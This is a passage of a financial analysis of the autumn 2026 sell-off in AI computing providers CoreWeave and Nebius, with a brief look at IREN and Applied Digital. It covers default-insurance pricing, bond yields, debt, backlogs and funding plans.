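A common assumption is that lenders recover 40 percent of what they are owed in a default. At 1,000 basis points, *s* is 0.10, and the implied default rate is 0.10/0.60, or about one in six per year. The implied chance of default within five years is then 1 − exp(−0.833), or 57 percent.

| Price of insurance | Date | Implied chance of default within five years |
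|---|---|---|
| 547 basis points | End of June | 37% |
| 881 | 12 October | 52% |
| 1,000 | Passed in the week of 12 October | 57% |
| 1,200 | Reuters' later figure for that week | 63% |
| 1,314 | 25 November | 67% |

On 15 October Reuters reported that a price of around 1,000 basis points implied a probability of default of nearly 63 percent. If recovery is 40 percent, that probability implies a price of 1,200 basis points, the figure Reuters gave the next day. Reuters may have rounded the price down, or its source may have assumed a higher recovery, since 50 percent recovery at 1,000 basis points also gives 63 percent.

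The implied probability of default depends heavily on the assumed recovery rate. If lenders recovered only 20 percent, the same 1,000 basis points would imply a 46 percent chance of default, and if they recovered 60 percent, it would imply 71 percent. A lower recovery rate reduces the implied probability because the seller loses more on each default, so fewer defaults justify the same premium. CoreWeave's unsecured lenders are late in the order of repayment and might well recover less than 40 percent.

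A bigger reason not to read these numbers as forecasts is that the formula assumes sellers of insurance only want to break even, when they also want a reward for taking the risk. CoreWeave would be most likely to default in a general slump in AI, when many of the sellers' other investments would be losing money too. If sellers wanted twice their expected losses, a price of 1,000 basis points would correspond to a 34 percent chance of default. Lenders who buy insurance to protect themselves can also push up its price, even if their view of CoreWeave hasn't changed.

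No one can observe the size of the reward, so the probability of default that traders had in mind is unknown. But the price rose from 547 to more than 1,000 basis points in less than four months, so traders had become much more worried about default or much less willing to bear the risk of it.

### Interest rates or a misunderstanding?

Analysts at BCA Research, an investment research firm, blamed the inflation figures for the sell-off. They called CoreWeave's business a "highly indebted play on future data center demand" and said other technology companies were, on average, much less sensitive to interest rates (quoted by KSL).

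The debt structure gives their argument some support. Burns's figures include up to $10.2 billion in floating-rate loans. If CoreWeave had drawn all of it and had no protection against rising rates, each extra percentage point would cost it about $100 million a year. CoreWeave also has to keep borrowing to build, unlike a software company with little debt.

Higher interest rates in general explain only a small part of the fall in the bonds. The 2032 bond yielded 9.675 percent when CoreWeave sold it in June and 15.7 percent on 20 October, an increase of six percentage points. That increase was larger than the entire 10-year Treasury yield, which peaked at just over 5.3 percent in the week of the sell-off. Most of it was extra yield that investors demanded for lending to CoreWeave.

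Most other junk borrowers fared better. The average junk bond yielded 8.41 percent on 14 October, an 18-month high but little more than half of CoreWeave's yield, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026). CoreWeave's bonds yielded about 10 percentage points more than Treasuries, while junk bonds overall averaged 3.16 points more. The weakest borrowers were also under strain, with the premium on bonds rated CCC rising from 9.04 points in early May to 12.67 on 13 October. Brian Therien, an analyst at the brokerage Edward Jones, told MarketWatch that CoreWeave's bonds were "trading more like triple-C" despite their higher rating.

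The two causes are hard to separate completely, because higher rates can make default more likely for a company that must borrow more each year, and its lenders may then want an even larger premium. The inflation news may therefore have set off a reaction much larger than the change in Treasury yields. But it can't have started the decline, since the bonds had already been falling for weeks, and the shares stayed down on Wednesday even after Treasury yields reversed.

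Michael Intrator, CoreWeave's chief executive, wrote in a memo to staff on Wednesday that a company building a new type of technology business would go through periods when "the market misunderstands and acts irrationally". He said he was confident in the business model. The company told MarketWatch that its backlog more than covered its debt obligations.

Intrator had an obvious reason to reassure his staff, but some outsiders agreed with him. Goldman's analysts argued that investors were overestimating CoreWeave's future borrowing costs and underestimating the returns on its computing equipment. The prices of the contract-backed loans also suggest that lenders still trusted the existing contracts.

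George Schultze, who runs an investment firm that specializes in troubled companies, took the opposite view. He told Burns that CoreWeave was a prime example of a company with too much debt, and that it would need to raise equity because lenders would not fund its plans forever.

Even if Intrator was right about the business, the sell-off could hurt CoreWeave by making it more expensive to raise money. Luke Yang, an analyst at Morningstar, told Burns that selling shares or convertible notes becomes the natural choice when bond yields rise this much. But CoreWeave's share price had also fallen, so the company would have to sell more shares to raise the same sum, leaving existing shareholders with a smaller stake. A bond sell-off can therefore directly reduce the value of the shares, even if CoreWeave never defaults.

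The evidence from October therefore supports a version of BCA's explanation that gives more weight to CoreWeave's debts than to the inflation figure. Intrator may still prove right that lenders overreacted, but that depends on whether CoreWeave fulfills its contracts and can finance the next ones.

### From November to early December

The bonds came under pressure again after the November elections. On 6 November the 2032 bond yielded more than 16 percent, and insuring CoreWeave's debt cost about eight times as much as insuring Nvidia's, according to *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt* (Owen, 2026). The cost of that insurance reached a new record of 1,314 basis points on 25 November, according to *CoreWeave (NASDAQ: CRWV) Credit Default Swaps Signal 68% Default Risk* (Prior, 2026), which also gives a yield of roughly 18 percent on the 2031 bond.

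The 2032 bond fell as low as 71.75 cents that week, then recovered to 79.25 cents on 3 December, slightly above its October low of 77.5 cents. Its yield, calculated as before, fell from about 17.8 percent to about 15.3 percent during the recovery. The cost of default insurance fell by more than 200 basis points in the week to 3 December but was still over twice its June level.

During the recovery, CoreWeave sold a new six-year loan of $4.35 billion, secured on AI chips and a contract with Meta. The loan had an investment-grade rating although the company is rated junk, as EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips* (2026) explains. Investors placed more than $10 billion of orders, and CoreWeave was able to reduce the interest rate from 3.25 to 3 percentage points above the benchmark.

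When the sale began, the loan offered a yield of about 7.6 percent, while the 2032 bond yielded about 16 percent, according to 金融界's *CoreWeave以Meta GPU租约抵押寻求43亿美元贷款 收益率7.6%* (2026). On $4.35 billion, that difference would be about $365 million a year. Lenders were clearly still willing to finance CoreWeave's chips if they had the first claim on Meta's payments.

But lenders wanted a higher premium than in the spring. In March, CoreWeave had paid 2.25 points above the benchmark on the floating-rate part of a similar Meta-backed loan. The premium had since risen by 0.75 points, even on some of the company's safest debt. The yield on its unsecured 2032 bond was still more than five points higher than in June.

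The shares recovered less than the bonds. On 3 December they closed at $54.62, about 10 percent below their 29 October price, while the 2032 bond was above its October low. Fear of default is therefore unlikely to explain all of the shares' fall in November.

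## CoreWeave's backlog and interest bill

CoreWeave published its results for July to September on 10 November 2026, after its shares had lost half their value in a month. The results gave little sign that customers were leaving. Revenue was $3.66 billion, up 168 percent from a year earlier, and the backlog had grown from $104 billion in June to $132.5 billion. But the company lost $709 million, compared with $110 million a year earlier (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*).

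### From revenue to the loss

The table shows the steps from the quarter's revenue to its loss. The figures for operating costs and for taxes and other items are calculated by subtraction from the numbers CoreWeave reported.

| July to September 2026 | $ million |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 3,661 |
| Operating costs, including depreciation | −3,454 |
| Operating income | 207 |
| Net interest expense | −846 |
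| Taxes and other items | −70 |
| Net loss | −709 |

Operating costs include electricity, data center rent, staff and depreciation. Depreciation spreads the price of equipment over the years a company expects to use it, so a GPU bought in September reduces profits for years afterwards. CoreWeave's capital expenditure in the quarter was $14.5 billion. If it depreciated that amount evenly over six years, depreciation would eventually rise by about $600 million a quarter. Revenue therefore has to keep growing just to cover equipment that CoreWeave has already bought.

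Before interest, the business made a profit, its first after three quarterly operating losses. Interest then took four times as much as the business had earned. It had been $310 million a year earlier, and CoreWeave attributed the increase mainly to having borrowed more, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss*. Debt rose from $35.6 billion at the end of June to $46.9 billion at the end of September. (The lower total of $42.7 billion that one Chinese outlet gave in December probably leaves out September's $4.2 billion of convertible notes, since the difference is exactly that amount.)

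*CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that CoreWeave put the average cost of its debt at 7.9 percent. Average debt during the quarter was roughly $41 billion, so a rate one percentage point lower would have saved about $100 million that quarter, and the loss would still have been about $600 million. Operating income would have covered the interest only if CoreWeave had borrowed at about 2 percent, far less than the US government was paying. The general level of interest rates therefore explains only a small part of the loss. Most of it came from the amount CoreWeave had borrowed before the equipment was earning enough to pay for it.

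### Interest against adjusted operating income

CoreWeave's profit target measures profit as adjusted operating income, which excludes share-based pay and some other costs but still subtracts depreciation. On 10 November it raised its 2026 target to between $1.275 billion and $1.375 billion. Three months earlier it had forecast $960 million to $1.15 billion, and analysts had expected $1.07 billion, according to Wheatley (2026), in *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*.

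CoreWeave's interest expense was $640 million in the second quarter of 2026 (EconoTimes, *CoreWeave’s Backlog Reaches About $104 Billion as Interest Expense Hits $640 Million*), and the company forecast $1.05 billion to $1.15 billion for the fourth. Interest for the last three quarters of the year would come to at least $2.5 billion, nearly twice the profit target for the whole year.

| Quarter | Adjusted operating income, $ million | Net interest, $ million | Share of interest covered |
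|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | about 217 | 310 | 70% |
| April–June 2026 | about 129 | 640 | 20% |
| July–September 2026 | 379 | 846 | 45% |
| October–December 2026 (forecast) | 747–847 | 1,050–1,150 | 65–81% |

The first two profit figures are estimates based on CoreWeave's revenue and profit margins. The fourth-quarter range is Global Data Center Hub's calculation of what CoreWeave has to earn to meet its full-year target.

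The interest bill was still growing, but profit was growing faster. If CoreWeave meets its forecasts, the gap between them will shrink from $467 million in the third quarter to between $203 million and $403 million in the fourth. That would improve interest coverage, but only to about its level a year earlier.

The interest forecast also implies more borrowing. At 7.9 percent, the debt outstanding at the end of September would cost about $926 million a quarter. Interest of $1.05 billion to $1.15 billion at the same rate would require average debt of $53 billion to $58 billion.

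Depreciation uses no cash, so over a single quarter it is a poor measure of whether CoreWeave can pay its lenders. But the contract-backed loans also require CoreWeave to repay principal every month or every quarter. Over the life of a loan, those payments use much of the cash that depreciation seems to leave available.

### Where the cash went

CoreWeave's operations brought in $1.975 billion of cash despite the loss. Customers' advance payments contributed $2.127 billion, while a rise in the amount customers owed CoreWeave reduced cash by $1.741 billion. Everything else, mainly the loss with depreciation and other noncash costs added back, brought in about $1.6 billion.

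Global Data Center Hub concluded from the size of these advances that customers had become an important source of funding. The increase in unpaid bills weakens that conclusion for the third quarter, because the two changes together brought in only $386 million. Some of each increase may also come from the same contracts, since an invoice for a prepayment can raise both figures before the customer pays.

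CoreWeave then spent $9.441 billion of cash on equipment, which left a gap of $7.466 billion, up from $4.711 billion in the first quarter and $5.743 billion in the second. The higher capital expenditure figure of $14.5 billion probably includes equipment that CoreWeave had received but not yet paid for, or had bought on credit from suppliers.

CoreWeave filled the gap by borrowing. *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) traced the new debt through the company's filings. During the quarter CoreWeave drew $5.1 billion on its newer contract-backed loans and repaid $1.1 billion on older ones. The parent company borrowed another $8.1 billion, made up of the convertible notes, $2.7 billion of credit from suppliers and $1.2 billion from a credit line.

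CoreWeave planned capital expenditure of $37 billion to $39 billion for the full year. It had raised the bottom of that range from $35 billion because it expected to deliver equipment to customers sooner. In November 2025, Agrawal, the finance chief, forecast capital expenditure of $12 billion to $14 billion for that year, according to Fortune (2025).

CoreWeave's spending was already worrying investors in February 2026, eight months before the bond sell-off. The shares fell sharply that month after the company forecast capital expenditure of $30 billion to $35 billion for the year. At the time, CoreWeave could still borrow without collateral at less than 10 percent.

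### Turning the backlog into revenue

The backlog more than doubled in a year, from just over $55 billion in September 2025 (CoreWeave, 2025). If most of the third quarter's revenue came from contracts already in the backlog, CoreWeave must have added about $32 billion of new business that quarter. That is hard to reconcile with a shortage of orders, though orders signed in the summer are weak evidence of how much computing customers will want in 2028.

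CoreWeave does not fully list the customers behind the total. Its largest customer supplied 30 percent of third-quarter revenue, or about $1.1 billion. *Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026) points out that the filing identifies this customer only by a letter. CoreWeave depended much more heavily on one customer in 2024, when Microsoft supplied 62 percent of its revenue.

By the end of September 2025, OpenAI had agreed to buy up to $22.4 billion of computing from CoreWeave and Meta up to $14.2 billion, together about two thirds of the backlog at the time. The two contracts carry very different risks, because Meta can pay from its advertising profits, while OpenAI relies much more on investors and rapid revenue growth. This helps explain why CoreWeave's shares fell so far on 4 December, after the report about OpenAI's revenue.

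At its third-quarter revenue rate, CoreWeave would take nine years to earn the $132.5 billion. The company expected annualized revenue of $20 billion to $21 billion by the end of December, which would shorten the time to a little over six years.

Electricity limits how quickly CoreWeave can work through its backlog. By the end of September the company had contracts for more than 4.6 gigawatts of power, but only about 1.7 gigawatts was in use. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) During the quarter it added more than 900 megawatts of contracts and switched on just over 200 megawatts. At that pace, it would take more than three and a half years to bring the remaining 2.9 gigawatts into use, or a little over two years at the faster pace of the first half of 2026.

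More than 1.3 gigawatts of the contracted power is outside the United States, in countries including India, Indonesia and Spain. CoreWeave depends on other companies and governments for grid connections and permits there.

In November, CoreWeave raised its targets for revenue and profit but still expected just over 1.85 gigawatts in use at the end of the year. Global Data Center Hub inferred that the improvement came from higher prices and a different mix of contracts. The numbers fit that explanation, since annual revenue per gigawatt would have to rise from about $8.6 billion in the third quarter to about $11 billion by the end of December. Some of that rise could also come from sites that had power in September but were not yet earning a full quarter's rent.

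CoreWeave said short-term contracts contributed to the higher margins but did not disclose how much revenue they supplied. These contracts let the company charge more while computing capacity is scarce, though they expire sooner.

### What lets a customer delay or leave

Late delivery is the clearest risk to the backlog, since customers pay only for what CoreWeave delivers. In November 2025 CoreWeave cut its revenue forecast for the year, saying that a data center developer was behind schedule. The affected customer agreed to move the delivery dates, so CoreWeave kept the full value of the contract.

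That concession was very valuable, because a year's delay did far less damage to the hypothetical project described earlier when the customer agreed to wait. Customers have good reason to wait when computing is scarce, but if rents fell below the contract price, the same delay might let them renegotiate or go elsewhere.

In January 2026 shareholders sued CoreWeave over the 2025 delays in federal court in New Jersey, alleging that it had overstated its ability to meet demand and hidden the risk of construction delays. To win, they generally have to show that executives misled them knowingly or recklessly, and that they lost money when the truth came out. The lawsuit had been public since January, so it is unlikely to have caused much of the autumn fall. It matters more as a reason to treat CoreWeave's delivery dates with caution.

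A customer might also ask for a lower price or a shorter contract. Cape Fear Advisors found that at least one lender had prepared for this. Under a loan with about $2.5 billion outstanding in September, CoreWeave must keep to the original repayment schedule even if it agrees to change a customer's contract, unless the lenders accept smaller payments. CoreWeave would then have to cover any shortfall with other funds. The parent company guarantees six of its seven contract-backed loans, at least in part, so a problem with one customer can affect the parent's other creditors and, eventually, its shareholders.

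### The funding plan

CoreWeave's unsecured bonds were yielding around 16 percent, so it needed to show that it could keep building without selling more of them. Agrawal told analysts on 10 November that the company did not intend to issue more parent-level unsecured debt through 2027 at current yields. He projected less than $5 billion of new parent-level debt of any kind over that period.

CoreWeave's debt rose by $25.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Cape Fear Advisors found that $14.5 billion of that, or 56 percent, was senior and convertible notes sold by the parent. The plan now largely rules out both kinds of borrowing. But the promise depends on yields, so CoreWeave could sell unsecured bonds again if yields fell.

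Customers are supposed to supply much of the replacement. Michael Intrator, the chief executive, expected about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits over the following three months. CoreWeave said that customers had prepaid on 70 percent of that year's deals and that some had paid for the entire contract in advance. If CoreWeave gives no discount for prepayment, it avoids the roughly $710 million a year that borrowing $9 billion at 7.9 percent would cost.

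But $9 billion is also about two and a half times what prepayments had added to operating cash in the previous nine months. More than $3 billion of it relates to equipment that is already running, which should make that part safer. Much of the rest presumably depends on equipment that CoreWeave still has to install. Prepayments also bring forward cash from later years, so CoreWeave will collect less from those customers in 2027 and 2028 while still having to run the machines and pay its lenders. By then it will need either new prepayments or a business that can cover its own costs.

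Contract-backed loans are the other main source of funding. CoreWeave said they could cover 70 to 100 percent of the spending on a deal. Cape Fear Advisors found lower figures in the loan agreements, 60 to 90 percent of the equipment's cost, with a 70 percent limit in the newest one. In November CoreWeave expected its next such loan to cost 7 to 7.5 percent, and within weeks it sold the Meta-backed loan at a yield close to that range.

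Hardware partners are also expected to help. Suppliers' credit to the parent had already grown from $4.2 billion in June to $6.9 billion in September. Nvidia, which makes most of CoreWeave's GPUs, bought $2 billion of CoreWeave's shares in January 2026. Nvidia also takes computing capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell to others, under an earlier agreement initially worth $6.3 billion, according to Sacra's *Nvidia backstop fuels CoreWeave expansion*. In August, Nvidia announced a plan with the investment firms Apollo, Blackstone, BlackRock and Brookfield to mobilize $500 billion for AI infrastructure, Fortune (2026) reported.

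This circular financing gives Nvidia a strong reason to keep CoreWeave in business. Nvidia's help would be less reliable in a general AI slump, when its own sales would be falling and several of its customers might need help at once. Even at its full initial value, the agreement on unsold capacity is worth less than two quarters of CoreWeave's revenue.

CoreWeave also set up a program to sell up to 35 million new shares. Selling all of them would have raised about $3.2 billion at the 6 October share price, but only $1.6 billion at the 6 November price.

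CoreWeave has to repay $10.97 billion of principal in 2027, up from the $6.18 billion it had faced in June. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that 43 to 62 percent of this, or $4.7 billion to $6.8 billion, falls outside the contract-backed loans. The rough calculation here assumes that CoreWeave also spends $38 billion on equipment in 2027, the middle of its range for 2026.

| 2027, $ billion | Loans cover 70% of spending | Loans cover 90% |
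|---|---|---|
| Spending the loans do not cover | 11.4 | 3.8 |
| Principal due outside the contract-backed loans | 4.7–6.8 | 4.7–6.8 |
| Total to find elsewhere | 16.1–18.2 | 8.5–10.6 |
| Left after $5 billion of parent-level debt and $1.6 billion of share sales | 9.5–11.6 | 1.9–4.0 |

CoreWeave would have to fund the amount in the last row, plus any interest and overheads that operating income doesn't cover, from prepayments, suppliers' credit and cash from operations. That looks manageable in the 90 percent case. In the 70 percent case, it would need another round of prepayments of roughly $9 billion in 2027, or much more help from its suppliers. It could also build less, which would reduce the money it needs but delay revenue from its backlog.

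The plan can survive a period of high yields on unsecured bonds if power arrives roughly on time, customers keep paying early and lenders keep accepting customer contracts as security. All three depend on demand for computing staying strong. If demand weakened, customers would have less reason to reserve capacity by paying early, and lenders would probably finance a smaller share of each deal. CoreWeave would then need money from shareholders or lenders to the parent company when they were least willing to provide it.

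### How the shares moved after the results

Investors initially responded well to CoreWeave's results. Its shares were up more than 5 percent in late trading on 10 November, according to Wheatley, and more than 7 percent at another point that evening, according to trend's *CoreWeave übertrifft Umsatzprognosen deutlich* (2026). The Nasdaq gained 1.6 percent the next day, which Prior attributed to the results.

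Some analysts remained unconvinced, and Dina quoted one who called CoreWeave "a structurally challenged business". The relief ended on 20 November, when CoreWeave fell with the rest of the market. By 3 December the shares had recovered to 19 percent above their 6 November price, but the report about OpenAI on 4 December wiped out most of that gain.

CoreWeave's debts made all these movements larger. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *CoreWeave CEO reveals $9 billion in customer prepayments funding GPU buildout* (2026), its shares were worth $22.4 billion on 10 November. That was less than half of what it owed, and shares and debt together came to about $69 billion. If investors decided that the whole business was worth 10 percent less and the debt kept its value, shareholders would lose $6.9 billion, or 31 percent. Shareholders in a company with no debt would lose only 10 percent. Borrowing could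 therefore account for much of the size of a fall even when the news concerned demand, as it did on 4 December.

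## Nebius: a similar fall with more cash

Debt alone does not explain how far neocloud shares fell. Nebius shares fell 47.7 percent between 6 October and 6 November, almost as much as CoreWeave's, which fell 49.9 percent, even though Nebius had much more cash relative to its debt. At the end of June, Nebius's cash equalled 80 percent of its debt, compared with 12 percent at CoreWeave, according to *How These Growth Stories Became Cautionary Debt Tales* (Sirois, 2026).

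### From Yandex to AI computing

Nebius was once the Dutch parent company of Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. Nasdaq halted trading in its shares in February 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In July 2024 the company sold the Russian business for more than $5 billion. It kept a few operations outside Russia, including a data center in Finland, and renamed itself Nebius. Its shares resumed trading that October. Arkady Volozh, a co-founder of Yandex, runs the company from Amsterdam.

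Nebius's largest contracts are with hyperscalers. In September 2025 Microsoft agreed to pay $17.4 billion through 2031 for computing from a new data center in Vineland, New Jersey. Two months later Nebius (2025) announced a five-year contract with Meta worth about $3 billion. In March 2026 Meta signed another five-year contract worth up to $27 billion, of which $12 billion is for dedicated capacity, according to the investment analyst wsm (2026).

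Three customers supplied 59 percent of Nebius's revenue in the second quarter of 2026. The software companies Databricks, Datadog, Palantir and Snowflake have since signed their first multi-year contracts with Nebius, which should slightly reduce its dependence on those three customers.

Nebius builds some of its data centers and leases others from developers. It plans a 240-megawatt site near Lille, France (Saifutdinova, 2026), and has committed about £1.7 billion to four sites in the UK (Nebius, 2026).

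### How Nebius pays for growth

Nebius sells shares more readily than CoreWeave does. In November 2025 it set up a program to sell up to 25 million shares gradually, according to Cunha (2025). Sirois reports that Nebius sold 12.7 million shares for roughly $2.8 billion, or about $220 each. At the 16 November closing price of $107.13, Nebius would have had to sell about 26 million shares to raise the same amount, which would have diluted existing shareholders about twice as much.

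The company has also sold a lot of convertible bonds. Suppose an investor can exchange a $1,000 bond for five shares. If the shares trade at $250, the investor converts and receives $1,250 worth, at the expense of the other shareholders. If they trade at $130, the five shares are worth $650, so the investor keeps the bond and Nebius eventually has to repay $1,000 in cash. A falling share price therefore makes Nebius more likely to have to repay its convertible bonds in cash, and it would have to sell more new shares to raise that cash.

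Customer prepayments look like the cheapest source of money. In the invented project described earlier, a prepayment of $1,000 million would cover the full construction cost. The company would pay no interest, and if the total price stayed the same, shareholders would keep $400 million instead of $108 million. A customer giving up that much interest would normally want a discount. Nebius said it was getting larger prepayments and higher prices at the same time, which suggests that computing capacity was still scarce. As at CoreWeave, though, prepayments leave less cash to collect in later years.

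Nebius also borrows from banks. Its first secured loan, backed by its GPUs, was for about $775 million, and in October it arranged another with Citi. Bank loans don't reduce shareholders' stakes, but Nebius has to refinance a short-term one soon, at whatever interest rate is available then.

### The August rally and the October fall

Nebius shares reached a closing high of $286.69 on 18 June. *DA Davidson Slashes Nebius Group* (Prior, 2026) reported that the investment firm D.A. Davidson cut its price target from $250 to $175 on 10 August because of construction delays at Vineland.

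Two days later Nebius reported second-quarter revenue of $582.3 million, up 454 percent from a year earlier, and its shares rose 30.5 percent. The revenue was less than 5 percent above the $557 million that analysts had expected, according to Webull. Volozh said Nebius "could sell today our entire 2027 capacity" but was keeping some back for short-term contracts at higher prices. Investors bought the shares even though they knew about the delays. D.A. Davidson must also have changed its mind, because its price target was back at $250 before the next results.

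The shares were still worth about $250 on 6 October, but had fallen to $162.03 by the morning of 22 October. About three quarters of the dollar fall between 6 October and 6 November therefore came before the elections and the spending news from Microsoft and Alphabet.

Nebius shares had dropped 6 percent that morning, although the company had just announced the Citi loan. *Nebius Declines 6% Despite Fresh Citi Financing* (Moadel, 2026) explains that the loan was due in just under a year and was meant to give Nebius time to arrange longer-term borrowing. CoreWeave fell 5 percent, while a fund of cloud computing companies fell only 1 percent. Cloudflare, an internet services company that relies much less on debt, rose 2 percent. A Barclays strategist said the same day that credit-market stress over AI spending was still mostly limited to neoclouds.

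Investors may have disliked the loan because lenders would be repaid before them, or because it showed that Nebius needed money soon. But CoreWeave fell almost as much that day, so the loan probably explains little of the drop. Still, new credit was not enough to reassure investors by late October.

### The third-quarter results

On 12 November Nebius reported revenue of $980.8 million for July to September, up 571 percent from a year earlier and 8 percent more than analysts had expected. The surprise was bigger than in August, yet the shares fell almost 17 percent that day, according to *Nebius - warum die Aktie fällt* (2026). They fell again on each of the next two trading days, and by 16 November they had dropped from $154.69 before the results to $107.13, a loss of 30.7 percent.

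Phillips (2026), in *Nebius Plans to Spend More Than $3 for Every $1 of Revenue*, reports that about $325 million of the revenue was a one-time payment under a new partner arrangement. Without it, revenue would have been about $656 million, only 13 percent more than the previous quarter. According to a call transcript from Stock Alarm, annualized revenue had already reached $3 billion in June, or $750 million a quarter. The underlying business therefore seems to have brought in less over the summer than June's rate implied.

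The one-time revenue also makes the profit look better. Nebius earned operating income of $50.4 million, according to 金融界's *股价跳水！Nebius(NBIS.US)全年营收指引不及预期、明年资本开支指引超400亿美元，难缓AI支出融资担忧* (2026). Without the partner arrangement, it would have made an operating loss, unless the arrangement cost at least $275 million to fulfill. Interest cost $112.5 million, and the company spent another $49.5 million encouraging holders of convertible bonds to exchange them for shares. After other income, it lost $37.5 million.

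Nebius reported a net profit of $393.3 million for the first nine months of the year, but only because it recorded a gain of $780.6 million on its investments in other companies.

#### The $2 billion test

Before the results, Thoelcke calculated that Nebius needed about $2 billion of revenue in the second half to reach its 2026 forecast of $3.0 billion to $3.4 billion. Revenue was $0.98 billion in the first half, and Nebius matched that in the third quarter. This brought revenue for the nine months to $1.96 billion, according to Telecompaper's *Nebius revenue jumps 571 percent to USD 981 million in Q3* (2026), so Nebius needed another $1.04 billion in the fourth quarter to reach the bottom of the range.

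Nebius was therefore barely on course. Without more one-time revenue in the fourth quarter, its other revenue would have to grow by about 59 percent in three months. The company expected to finish at the low end of its range, while analysts had hoped for about $3.37 billion.

Nebius blamed late construction by outside landlords, which had delayed some capacity until the first half of 2027. The German report *Bauverzug* (2026) identifies missing power connections as the cause. The company said it did not expect the US election results to affect construction, so the existing delays seem to have affected its forecast more than the politics that had frightened investors a week earlier.

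#### The cost of growing in 2027

Nebius had $7.43 billion in cash at the end of September and $14.0 billion of long-term debt. It had spent $15.43 billion on capital expenditure in nine months and raised its full-year plan to about $27 billion, from a range of $20 billion to $25 billion. That implies spending about $11.6 billion in the fourth quarter, more than all its cash, which helps explain why it had taken out a loan due within a year.

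Nebius forecast 2027 revenue of $12 billion to $13 billion and capital expenditure of $40 billion to $45 billion. It expected prepayments to rise from about $10 billion in 2026 to between $17 billion and $20 billion in 2027. It expected prepayments and contract-backed debt together to cover 75 to 85 percent of the capital expenditure.

If these forecasts are right, Nebius will need roughly $10 billion to $21 billion of new contract-backed loans in 2027. It will also need $6 billion to $11 billion from its operations, cash, other borrowing or share sales.

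Recent contracts gave the prepayment forecast some support. Contracts with prepayments made up more than 90 percent of the value signed in the third quarter, according to 东方财富网's *Nebius第三季度客户预付款覆盖相关资本开支逾100% 2027年资本开支计划达400亿至450亿美元* (2026). Those prepayments covered more than the cost of the equipment for the contracts, compared with 50 to 60 percent of it in the second quarter. Customers who pay this much in advance must want the computing badly, but Nebius has to keep finding them, and it also has to buy equipment for older contracts with smaller prepayments.

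D.A. Davidson halved its price target to $125. Citi, which had an interest in Nebius's success because it had recently lent to the company, cut its target to $215, still about twice the market price. Barron's reported that analysts saw the spending as the problem, not demand (cited by Phillips).

The results explain only part of the three-day fall. Investors were also selling AI shares because Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive that week. On 16 November, CoreWeave fell 6.1 percent and Nebius fell 7.6 percent.

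### Why Nebius fell as far as CoreWeave

Nebius lost $37.5 million, or $0.13 a share, which implies about 288 million shares. At $107.13 each, they were worth about $31 billion. The table uses that estimate.

| | Nebius | CoreWeave |
|---|---|---|
| Cash, 30 June | $8.0 billion | $6.4 billion |
| Debt and similar obligations, 30 June | $10.1 billion | $51.6 billion |
| Debt, 30 September | $14.0 billion (long-term only) | $46.9 billion |
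| Market value of shares | about $31 billion (16 November) | $22.4 billion (10 November) |
| Shares plus September debt, divided by annualized third-quarter revenue | about 17, without the one-time revenue | about 5 |

CoreWeave's June figure is the broader measure of its debt mentioned earlier.

Nebius fell so far largely because its starting valuation was high. On 6 October its shares were worth about $72 billion and its debt about $14 billion, so investors were valuing the whole business at roughly $86 billion. The shares lost about $34 billion in the following month. If the debt kept its value, the business lost 40 percent of its value. CoreWeave's shares were worth roughly $45 billion on 6 October, on top of $47 billion of debt. They lost about $22 billion, which was half their value but only about a quarter of the value of the business.

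The two stocks fell by similar percentages, but for different reasons. CoreWeave's shareholders suffered from the company's large debt, while Nebius's had paid a price that depended on years of very fast growth. Nebius's high valuation cannot explain why the fall began in October, though, because the stock had been even more expensive in June.

Nebius's need for outside money fits the timing better, because its shares began to fall as CoreWeave's bonds were falling. But higher interest costs alone are too small to explain the drop. Even after the planned prepayments, Nebius would need $20 billion to $28 billion for its 2027 spending. If it borrowed all of that and paid three percentage points more for five years, the extra interest would be at most $4.2 billion, about an eighth of the market value it had lost by 6 November.

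Investors could reasonably have feared that Nebius would have to build less or sell shares at a low price. To raise $6 billion, it would have had to issue 24 million new shares at the 6 October price, increasing the share count by 8 percent, or 56 million at the 16 November price, increasing it by 19 percent. The fall therefore made the funding problem worse for shareholders, as it had at CoreWeave.

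Some investors were probably also selling all neocloud stocks without looking closely at each company's accounts. In the reversal of 24 November, Nebius, CoreWeave and IREN all fell by similar amounts, although none had just published results. But between 6 and 16 November, when CoreWeave and Nebius both reported earnings, CoreWeave's shares rose 9 percent and Nebius's fell 18 percent. CoreWeave had raised its profit target and promised to limit its riskiest borrowing, while Nebius had raised its spending and warned of data center delays.

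## IREN and Applied Digital: two companies that came from bitcoin mining

IREN owed less than CoreWeave or Nebius, yet its shares fell further over the autumn. Applied Digital mostly owns data centers, not GPUs. It leases the data centers to companies such as CoreWeave, so its lenders depend on CoreWeave's ability to pay the rent.

### From bitcoin to AI

Bitcoin miners run specialized computers around the clock to earn newly issued bitcoin. Electricity is their main running cost, so they looked for remote sites with cheap power and secured large grid connections. The mining machines are useless for AI, but the grid connections are valuable because a new one can take years to get.

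IREN mined bitcoin itself and is now replacing its mining machines with GPUs. By November it had secured more than 5 gigawatts of power, according to 金融界's *IREN(IREN.US)Q1 AI云收入环比暴增182% 200亿美元订单积压在手* (2026). IREN was testing the GPUs in its first data center for Microsoft 14 months after breaking ground, while the industry norm is 18 months for the building alone.

Applied Digital housed other companies' mining machines and still does, at two sites in North Dakota. It also rented out GPUs itself until May 2026, when it moved that business into ChronoScale, a separate listed company of which it owns about 96 percent. Applied Digital's main business now is building AI data centers and leasing them for 15 years at a time.

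The table compares what a megawatt earns in each business, based on figures from Applied Digital (2026) and IREN.

| What the customer rents | Revenue per megawatt per year |
|---|---|
| Space and electricity for bitcoin machines (Applied Digital) | $0.5 million |
| An AI data center without computers (Applied Digital) | $1.8 million |
| GPUs, under IREN's Microsoft contract | about $10 million |
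| GPUs, under a five-year contract IREN signed this autumn | $22 million |

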